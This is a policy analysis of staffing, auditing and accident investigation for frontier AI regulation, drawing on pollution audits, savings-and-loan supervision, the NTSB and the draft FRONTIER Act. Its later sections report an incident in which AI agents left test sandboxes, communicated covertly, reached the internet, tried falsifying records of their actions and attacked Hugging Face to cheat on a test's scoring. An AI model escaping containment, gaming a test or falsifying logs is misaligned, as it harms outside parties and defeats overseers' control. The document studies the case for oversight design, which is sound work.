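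Inspectors can do this well even if most of the plants they visit are not extreme polluters. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters, inspecting one of them prevents 20 tonnes of pollution, and inspecting any other plant prevents one tonne (all figures are invented). Twenty random inspections will reach two extreme polluters on average and prevent 58 tonnes. If inspectors instead reach eight extreme polluters in 20 visits, they will prevent 172 tonnes, about three times as much. This fits the study's conclusion that Gujarat's officials had poor information about pollution and would have done better still with good monitoring.

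The threefold difference comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct finding that the extra visits achieved little. That finding doesn't contradict the California study, in which random inspections reduced injuries. In Gujarat, officials were already visiting the worst plants, so most of the extra visits went to plants where there was less to find.

Gujarat's inspectors could choose which plants to visit, but they couldn't change the pollution limits. The study therefore shows the value of judgement within a compliance mandate, not the value of a broader mandate. An AI regulator that oversees only a handful of frontier developers would have little trouble choosing which company to visit. But it would also have to choose which models, test records and safeguards to examine, and staff who didn't understand the technology would be choosing almost at random.

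### The supervisors who wouldn't move to Dallas

Better evidence on judging safety comes from US savings and loan associations, which mostly took deposits and made home loans. In the early 1980s, two groups oversaw them. Examiners, who had something close to a compliance mandate, worked for a federal board in Washington and checked each association's books for technical breaches of the rules. They weren't supposed to judge what its loans were worth, and couldn't ask it to correct anything. Supervisors, who had something close to a safety mandate, worked for regional Federal Home Loan Banks. They visited associations, judged the quality of the loans and managers, and pressed directors to fix whatever looked unsafe.

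In September 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Only two worked in the field, and they split almost 500 associations. A few years later, a supervisor normally handled three associations at most.

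Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment because Dallas's better transport links, not the associations' health, prompted it. They compared federally chartered associations in the region with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same federal rules. The figures here are from their 2018 draft.

- By the end of 1985, associations in the region had put about 7 percentage points more of their assets into risky property lending and investment than they otherwise would have.
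- Their total assets grew 15–21% faster.
- Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose slightly as a share of assets. But this was due to accounting devices, and the ratio of sounder capital to assets fell by about one percentage point.

The change in capital shows why it mattered who was checking, because someone who only compared the reported capital ratio with the legal minimum would have seen an improvement.

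Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of oversight caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This figure is rougher than the others because they worked it out from how the same risks affected associations in other regions. Failures in the region were also more expensive, partly because insolvent associations stayed open longer.

The region depended heavily on oil, so a boom and bust in oil prices could have produced a similar pattern. But comparable commercial banks in the same places, which had a different supervisor, didn't take more risks. And associations in Arkansas took more risks than those in neighbouring Missouri, although neither state produced much oil.

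In early 1986 the other regional banks agreed to lend 250 staff for six weeks, and risk-taking stopped increasing when the staff arrived. The staff knew little about the local associations, so experienced outsiders can evidently do a lot of good quickly.

The study can't separate the effects of losing judgement from those of losing routine checks. Most examiners kept their jobs, but the disruption reduced the number of examinations per association by 28%, and many of the examinations that still took place lasted less than a day. The study does show that the same rules can produce very different behaviour when nobody enforces them. It also shows how fragile a small expert team can be. The region lost most of its supervisors within months and took more than two years to recover, in part because the White House was trying to shrink the government. An AI regulator could lose as many people if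 developers made a few generous job offers.

### What the staff would do

| Job | What staff have to find out | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Whether the developer ran the tests and followed the procedures it promised | Mostly auditors and lawyers, with some engineers to read the test records |
| Adequacy assessment | Whether the tests and safeguards are good enough | Engineers who can attack a model's safeguards, and specialists in fields such as biology and computer security |
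| Preventing harm | Which hazards nobody has written down yet, and how to reduce them | The same specialists, plus people who look for patterns across companies and can respond quickly |

In the earlier example of models that share login credentials, a compliance auditor could confirm from the company's records that it ran the two sets of tests it promised. An adequacy assessor would need to run many copies of the model together and recognise that something was wrong, which takes skilled staff, access to the model and a secure place to run it. A regulator with a safety duty would then have to check whether other developers' models did the same thing, and know enough to judge whether a proposed fix would work.

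A narrow mandate saves less on staff if it covers goal-setting rules, since checking those takes nearly the same skills as an adequacy assessment.

### Staff, budgets and pay today

The table gives approximate figures for three AI bodies and for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), mostly from 2025.

| Body | Staff | Money | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 | Part of the European Commission's budget | EU pay scales, with many specialists on fixed-term contracts |
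| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | About £66 million a year | Up to about £145,000 for technical staff |
| CAISI | Probably a few dozen | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Federal limits, a little under $200,000 for most staff |
| NRC | About 2,800 | Just under $1 billion a year, mostly from fees on the industry | Similar federal limits, with exceptions for some specialists |

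The AI Office has the broadest legal powers of the three AI bodies, but many of its staff do other work, such as promoting the use of AI. Only one of its units specialises in AI safety. The British institute has no power over companies, yet is probably better equipped to judge a model. This helps explain why developers have been willing to give it access.

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant site. They work there full time and can go almost anywhere without an escort. The agency limits how long they can stay at one site so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Since there are more than 50 sites, this takes over 100 inspectors, and specialists elsewhere help them.

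AI regulators would need far fewer people to do something similar. If a regulator posted ten people at each of five frontier developers, at a total cost of $500,000 per person per year (an invented figure), it would spend $25 million a year. Governments can afford this, but they may struggle to find 50 suitable people, because experienced researchers at leading AI companies can earn several times the federal pay limit.

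*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, by Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes a similar point about CAISI. Testing a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so at around $100 million a year the main constraints would be the cost of scarce experts and of secure computers for classified work. Special hiring rules can help the government recruit faster, but they don't close the pay gap.

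Some researchers would accept less money to work on public safety or to test several companies' models, and the British institute has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a regulator that recruits from developers, and whose staff may later return to them, needs rules to prevent conflicts of interest. Khan suggests making staff stay out of decisions about former employers and wait before moving to companies they have overseen.

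### One line in the FRONTIER Act

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, let it charge fees to IVOs and large developers, and let it pay critical technical experts more than the standard federal scale allows. Congress still has to pass a spending bill to provide authorised money, but the authorisation shows the committees that write those bills how much the programme is supposed to cost.

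The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would also have given CAISI a legal basis. The Secretary of Commerce would have had 60 days to establish it and another three months to appoint a director. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that CAISI currently has no formal authorisation from Congress. A future administration could therefore close it without asking Congress. CAISI also lost two senior figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, around the middle of 2026.

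The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, doesn't mention CAISI. It creates the Under Secretary's office through one line in its definitions, which specifies only the official's title and who appoints them. The Act doesn't authorise a budget or special pay, and it gives the office only a limited power to charge fees.

The new office would have a lot to do in its first 180 days. Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, it would have to issue:

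- minimum requirements for developers' frameworks;
- rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, including how to prevent conflicts of interest and what every assessment must cover;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger further duties.

For each set of rules, it would have to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final rules. Federal agencies often take more than a year to do this, and they usually already have a head, lawyers and an office when they start. If the rules were late, the Under Secretary couldn't properly begin licensing IVOs, and the adequacy assessments would be late too.

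The bill allows the Under Secretary to set up panels of outside experts to advise on IVO licences, which would help a little. But it also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, and an office without its own experts might not notice when that happens.

Congress could solve the funding problem later through an ordinary spending bill, and the Commerce Department could lend staff from CAISI. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by law (House Science Committee, 2026). But if legislators want the new office to evaluate other people's judgements, they should probably decide who will work there before the 180-day period begins.

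### When the reviewer runs out of time

Limited staff matter even more if a law lets a company proceed when the reviewer misses a deadline. OpenAI proposed such a system in its June 2026 blueprint for federal law. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend ways to make them safer, but couldn't block their release. If it didn't finish in time because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. As Khan points out, this would make the evaluation requirement least effective when CAISI was most overloaded.

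An agency with enough staff to evaluate every model released in a year can still miss deadlines when several models arrive at once. Suppose it has two teams, each team takes 30 days to evaluate a model, and the law sets a 30-day deadline. The teams can evaluate 24 models a year, and developers release 20. If five of those models arrive on the same day, the agency can finish two by the deadline, and developers can release the other three without a completed evaluation. A 30-day extension would let the agency finish two more, leaving one unfinished. If every model had to wait for its evaluation, the teams would finish all five, but the last developer would wait 90 days.

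The agency needs enough people for its busiest month, not an average one, because AI companies often release models within weeks of each other to keep up with competitors. A developer that expected a bad result would also have a reason to submit its model when the agency was already busy.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act has the same weakness, and so did US drug law until 1962, when Congress ended approval by default. As a compromise, Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The agency couldn't delay a model indefinitely, but a persistently understaffed agency would miss the second deadline too.

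Khan also warns against overriding state laws before the federal system can work. The blueprint depends on measuring risks such as loss of control, and nobody has agreed on how to do that yet. But Congress could override state laws the day it passed a bill, so the new rules could be unenforceable for several years after the state laws stopped applying.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

If governments can't hire enough experts, they could require companies to hire private ones. Economists have tested how well this works in Gujarat, where since 1996 the most polluting plants have had to commission a yearly audit from a private firm or engineering college. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and send their report to the regulator.

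Plants in this system chose and paid their own auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. The rules required auditors to have relevant qualifications, renew their certification every two years, and audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for false reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently making up their readings.

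The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. In about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

1. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept it.
2. They paid auditors 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
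4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because much lower ones might have looked suspicious. The reforms made such false reports about 80% less likely.

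Plants with the new kind of audit also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. More accurate audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had usually ignored them.

Some audit firms inspected plants under both systems at the same time, and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old system's main problem wasn't a lack of skill in measuring pollution. If a law requires auditors to be competent but lets companies hire their own, competent auditors may still write favourable reports.

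The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though other evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. Auditors in other industries and countries may also behave differently. According to 3ie, which helped fund the research, the results convinced Gujarat's regulator to start changing its rules to make audits independent.

### Could the same reforms work for AI?

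| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Random assignment | A central fund | Independent engineers, who repeat 20% of readings |
| Compliance auditors under the FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely |
| IVOs under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | The developer | The Under Secretary, who can order another assessment or revoke a licence |
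| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody routinely |

The IVO system is stronger than Gujarat's old one, mainly because the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO whose verified models turn out not to be safe enough. Whether this threat works depends on how likely it is that someone will discover a lenient assessment. Let *G* be what an IVO gains from being lenient, such as a renewed contract, let *P* be what it loses if it is caught, and let *q* be the probability of getting caught. An IVO that cares only about money will be honest if

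*q* × *P* > *G*

Suppose leniency is worth $10 million to an IVO and losing its licence would cost it $100 million (both figures are invented). If an independent team rechecks one assessment in five and always notices leniency, the expected penalty is $20 million, so the IVO does better by being honest. But if nobody rechecks assessments, and only a catastrophe with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening would expose the leniency, the expected penalty is $100,000.

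Rechecks raise *q*. Random assignment and central payment reduce *G*, because auditors can no longer expect to win more business by being lenient. Duflo and colleagues argue that these reforms depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned.

Congress could have the Under Secretary collect fees from the largest developers and assign an IVO to each. With few IVOs and developers, rotating assignments might be better than randomizing them, because each IVO would have time to learn how a company worked. Developers would probably object to sharing their secrets with an assessor they hadn't chosen. Supporters of IVOs, such as Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the model, might also object that this would weaken competition. But the Under Secretary could still make IVOs compete by giving more work to those whose assessments proved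 accurate, much as Gujarat's researchers paid accurate auditors more.

Measuring accuracy is the harder problem. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat's reforms therefore suit compliance audits better than adequacy assessments. A second team can easily check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, and can repeat many of them.

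A regulator could also test assessors by giving them a model with a known flaw. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could interact with the model but couldn't examine its inner workings or training data, did not. Tests like this could show which IVOs are competent and what access they need, but not that an IVO would find a completely new kind of flaw.

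All of these checks require the government to have some experts of its own. Private assessors can reduce the number of staff a regulator needs, but government experts still have to recheck the assessors' work and decide whether a disputed assessment was wrong.

Khan questions whether private assessors are necessary. Governments usually rely on them when there is too much work for officials, as with the many cloud computing services that want to sell to US agencies. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff might be able to assess them directly. This argument, like Gottheimer's objection to outside testers, seems most persuasive where assessors need classified information. For other risks, its strength depends on whether a government office could attract the right people, and an IVO could at least offer them better pay.

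### Proposals for private audits

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside reviewer check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, all of which are compliance audits but which differ in, for example, what information the reviewer sees and how much the company publishes. They acknowledge that reviews cost money and could expose secrets, but think practices from other industries can reduce these problems.

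*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, and also evaluate systems and practices against outside standards. It describes four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. If developers and governments used these levels, the public would learn much more from a phrase like "independently audited" than it does now. But the higher levels require deep access to a company's confidential information and auditors with the expertise to use it.

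There may not be enough qualified auditors for either proposal. Khan notes that the pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI barely exists and will take years to build. The FRONTIER Act sets a fairly relaxed standard for compliance auditors, who must show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in a few specialists. Such a firm may be able to check records against a framework, but it would be a poor judge of whether the framework was adequate.

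Embedding evaluators inside a company for long periods could make better use of scarce experts. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work this way, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators could examine models that the company used only internally, and might hear about a problem from the engineers who found it.

Embedded evaluators could also become too close to the developer. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The NRC's resident inspectors face a similar risk, but the government employs them and moves them between sites. Boeing's representatives had much less protection because they depended on the company for their pay and promotion. Embedded evaluators will be more like the NRC's inspectors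 if the developer can't remove them for an unwelcome finding and they can report it to the government without the developer's permission.

Independence and competence can also conflict. The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them, and many own shares in those companies. The FRONTIER Act leaves the Under Secretary to decide how strictly its independence requirement for IVOs applies to former employees of developers. An IVO could require new staff to sell their shares, though shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Rules that excluded everyone with a recent connection to a developer might leave very few people who could do the work.

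## Who should investigate accidents?

Ideally, an organisation that neither regulates the company nor depends on its goodwill would investigate. In US aviation, a separate board finds out why aircraft crash, and it sometimes concludes that the regulator was partly to blame. The board can't make anyone follow its advice, and a similar one for chemical accidents has achieved less. AI has no such board. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI investigated itself and invited three outside researchers to examine part of the incident.

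### Why aviation separates the investigator from the regulator

A regulator's own decisions may have contributed to an accident. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, so if it alone had investigated the two crashes, it would have been judging its own staff's work.

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) explains that a 1974 law cut the board's ties to the department and authorised it to evaluate how well government agencies protect transport safety. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. The board investigates every civil aviation accident in the US, as well as serious accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines.

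The NTSB can demand evidence, but it can't make rules or start enforcement action. It isn't completely separate from punishment, though, because it hears appeals from pilots and others whom the FAA has penalised.

The board relies on the companies it investigates for some of its technical knowledge. An aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and the FAA usually help gather the facts, for instance by explaining how a part works. The board's staff then analyse the evidence without them, and the board's members vote on the probable cause. The companies can submit their own conclusions but can't edit the report. Federal law stops people from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

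By September 2025 the NTSB had issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients. It has generally reported that recipients adopt a little over 80% of them, which is impressive for a body that can't give orders. But the board decides which responses are acceptable, and a small change to a training manual counts as much as new equipment for every airliner. The transportation secretary has to answer each recommendation within 90 days, which makes it hard for the FAA to ignore the board quietly.

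### What happens when the regulator disagrees

The January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington shows the value of this independence. According to AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026), a helicopter route left at most 75 feet between helicopters and planes landing on one of the airport's runways. The FAA hadn't moved the route after a very similar near miss in 2013, and it refused a regional supervisor's 2023 request to reduce traffic at the airport.

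The NTSB put much of the blame on the FAA. It found that the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from planes, and had failed to review its data or act on earlier recommendations (summarised in Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). If the FAA had investigated the accident itself, it might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had an obvious reason to emphasise the pilots' mistakes.

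According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board issued urgent recommendations about the airspace in March 2025, less than two months after the collision, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately.

The NTSB's advice on equipment has had much less effect. Since 2008 the board has recommended systems that show pilots where nearby aircraft are. Aircraft near busy airports already have to broadcast their positions, but most don't have to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts. A Senate bill to require this equipment fell one vote short in the House in February 2026. House leaders preferred a bill that would have asked the FAA to draft a rule and exempted business jets and small planes in some airspace, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). The NTSB publicly refused to support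 it. The House passed a version in April by 396 votes to 10, and the two chambers still hadn't agreed in late July.

In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB* that the NTSB had then rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its recommendations unacceptable, including the reply on this equipment.

An independent investigator can make a regulator defend its inaction in public, but someone else has to require the fix. If an AI regulator had only a compliance mandate, it might have no duty to respond when an investigator told it about a new hazard.

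### The same design with a weaker record

Congress copied much of the NTSB's design when it created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990. Like the NTSB, the board has five seats, investigates accidents and makes recommendations, and can't set safety standards or impose fines. But it didn't begin work until 1998 and has struggled since.

- It has been slow. It took more than four years to finish its report on a 2014 gas release that killed four workers at a DuPont plant in Texas.
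- It was down to a single member for more than a year from 2020.
- The 1990 law told it to write a rule requiring companies to report accidents. It did so only in 2020, after a court ordered it to.
- In 2006 it asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, for a general standard on combustible dust. The agency started work in 2009 and dropped the project in 2017.

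The last of these isn't really the chemical board's fault, since the NTSB has also waited many years for some of its recommendations. The chemical board has carried out respected investigations, and companies have adopted many of its proposals. But it has a budget of about $14 million and fewer than 50 staff, while the NTSB gets $145 million and had 416 employees in September 2025. President Trump has proposed closing the chemical board more than once.

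Aviation also has advantages that Congress can't easily copy. Crashes get a lot of public attention, and the FAA controls almost everything the NTSB wants to change about flying. An AI investigator would probably be more like the chemical board, because it would have few cases, a small staff and a new regulator that might lack the power to act on its advice.

### Candour and punishment

Investigators learn most from people who admit what went wrong, and people are less willing to do so if they could lose their jobs for it. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned pilots at other airlines.

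In 1976 the FAA set up a confidential system for reporting aviation mistakes. It had NASA run the system because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes the names from the reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, so the FAA gives up fairly little enforcement power in exchange for the information.

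A company deciding whether to report an incident faces a similar choice. Let *F* be what reporting would cost it in fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, let *H* be the extra penalty for hiding the incident, and let *q* be the probability that someone finds out anyway. A company that cares only about money will report the incident if

*F* < *q* × (*F* + *H*)

Suppose reporting would cost $20 million and there is a 10% chance of discovery (both figures are invented). The penalty for hiding the incident then has to exceed $180 million. If the government is more lenient with companies that come forward, so that reporting costs only $10 million, a penalty above $90 million is enough. If the cost stays at $20 million but the chance of discovery rises to 50%, the penalty only has to exceed $20 million.

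An AI model's attack on another company is likely to be discovered, since the victim may notice. Discovery is much less likely when a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems. Leniency is therefore most useful for internal incidents and near misses, which also provide lessons with the least harm.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is only partly designed to encourage candid reporting. Developers and members of the public could report incidents confidentially, and the Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff who need the information. But state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and could also sue developers for breaking the same section of the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Because of that risk, a developer's lawyers would probably keep its reports short.

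The public would learn little from the reports either. The Under Secretary would publish nothing more detailed than an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Since there are only about five frontier developers, a useful description of an incident would often identify the company, so officials would have to leave out much of what engineers elsewhere need to know.

### How quickly must companies report?

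| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | The state's new office for frontier AI |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Under Secretary, or a law enforcement agency in urgent cases |
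| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office |
| US rule on chemical accidents | 8 hours | The Chemical Safety Board |

Short reporting deadlines help investigators preserve evidence and warn other companies. The first report will often be wrong or incomplete, so the FRONTIER Act sensibly lets developers amend it.

The bill's 72-hour period starts when the developer has learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. This protects a company that doesn't know about an incident. It also makes the deadline depend on how well the company's staff share information with each other, which mattered in the Hugging Face case.

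### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Some copies of the models escaped their isolated test systems and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and other accounts describe the main events as follows.

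- **May:** During training, AI agents began leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. One of its teams noticed both behaviours late in the month.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
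- **4–7 July:** The agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff fixed the weakness they knew about, and the company let its evaluations resume.
- **11–13 July:** About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. It had also told law enforcement, but didn't know whose agent it was, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.
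- **19–21 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, notified the company, and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

The managers who handled the outage in early July didn't know about the agents' messages or understand why they mattered, although some of their colleagues had seen such messages more than a month earlier.

### Who investigated?

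OpenAI led the main investigation, with advice from outside firms including CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. Hugging Face published its own technical account. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at the company over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the arrangement in detail. The table compares this arrangement with an NTSB investigation of a plane crash.

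| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after a plane crash |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | OpenAI, by invitation | The board, as the law requires |
| Who sets the questions | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | The board |
| Access to evidence | Whatever OpenAI agreed to provide | The board can demand evidence |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | The board, within legal limits on trade secrets and some recordings |
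| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 | Government funding |

OpenAI gave the investigators quite generous access. It provided about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. When the investigators found gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. They report that, except where noted, the company's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

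However, the agreement excluded many of the questions a regulator would most want to answer. The investigators didn't assess whether the company's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, how training produced the behaviour, or whether the planned fixes would stop it happening again. OpenAI's own report covers much of this, but Wijk and colleagues didn't see it before publication and weren't asked to check it.

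The investigators also had far too much material for three people to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They couldn't question the other model, which was responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. This was a reasonable safety measure, but a law could require developers to preserve such a model and let investigators study it securely.

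The investigators needed an invitation, and they acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this, because airlines can't decide whether it investigates.

### What could an overseer have done beforehand?

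No US law in force at the time appears to have required an audit of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, so we can only infer what an auditor would have found. The 2025 version focuses on testing models for dangerous capabilities and on having suitable safeguards before release. It requires safeguards during development mainly for models at its highest risk level.

A compliance auditor would probably have asked whether OpenAI had tested its models' hacking skills, classified the results correctly and approved the right safeguards. The test that led to the breach would have counted as evidence of compliance, because OpenAI ran it to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they needed. An auditor might also have examined the company's security, but could have reported weak isolation between test systems as a violation only if OpenAI had promised better isolation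 in its framework.

Timing would have been another problem. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and the attack began only 46 days later, on 11 July. An annual audit consisting of a short visit on a random date would have had about a one-in-eight chance of falling within that period.

A body with a safety duty and suitable powers could have required much more. After the May observations, it could have told OpenAI to stop similar tests until engineers understood how the agents were communicating, and to make sure the security team knew about it. It could also have questioned the test itself. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Giving agents a safe way to abandon a hopeless task might have removed much of their reason to cheat.

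But the body would have had to know about the behaviour and take it more seriously than OpenAI's staff did. Axios quotes the company's admission that, with "the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Officials who received a brief report on 27 June might have agreed that the evaluation could continue. A regulator's staff inside the company would have been more likely to connect that alert with what another team had seen in May.

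An IVO under the FRONTIER Act might also have noticed the weak isolation, even though one of the models was never meant for release. But OpenAI might not have had to follow its advice.

### Would OpenAI have had to report it?

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. We can again only infer whether the breach would have counted as one, since the bill isn't law and no court has interpreted it.

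1. **Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.** OpenAI's account doesn't describe the agents copying or changing any weights, so this probably doesn't apply.
2. **A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.** Nothing suggests more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
3. **The developer loses control of a model.** The bill doesn't define this. Hundreds of agents attacking another company without the developer's knowledge would seem to qualify on any ordinary reading.
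4. **A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Some agents experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. However, Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, notes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This one could go either way.

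The breach therefore probably meets the definition through loss of control. If the 72 hours began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, the company would have had until 23 July to report. It went public on 21 July, so it could easily have met the deadline.

A stricter regulator might argue that OpenAI had already lost control in late May, when a team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On that view, a report would have been due around the end of May, about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI could reply that agents often find shortcuts in training, and that reporting every one would overwhelm officials with trivial incidents. The Under Secretary could reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of what counts as losing control.

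California's SB 53, which was in force at the time, is narrower. It counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either here. OpenAI may have had no duty to report the breach to California unless the agents' deception met the fourth test, which is nearly the same in both texts.

### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. After the Hugging Face breach, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious AI incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks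 or months, and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner after a narrower first investigation, much as the NTSB does with its preliminary reports.

METR's proposal describes what investigators should do, and it would work whether their access is voluntary or a legal right. In September 2026, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* surveyed the main bills in Congress, and none of those it describes would create an accident investigator. Of these bills, the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, responds most directly to the breach. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

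In the meantime, law enforcement may investigate accidents. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Attorneys general can compel a company to hand over evidence, which METR and Redwood couldn't do. But their job is to find out whether someone broke the law, so employees will be careful about what they say, and an investigation that finds no violation may never produce a public explanation of the accident.

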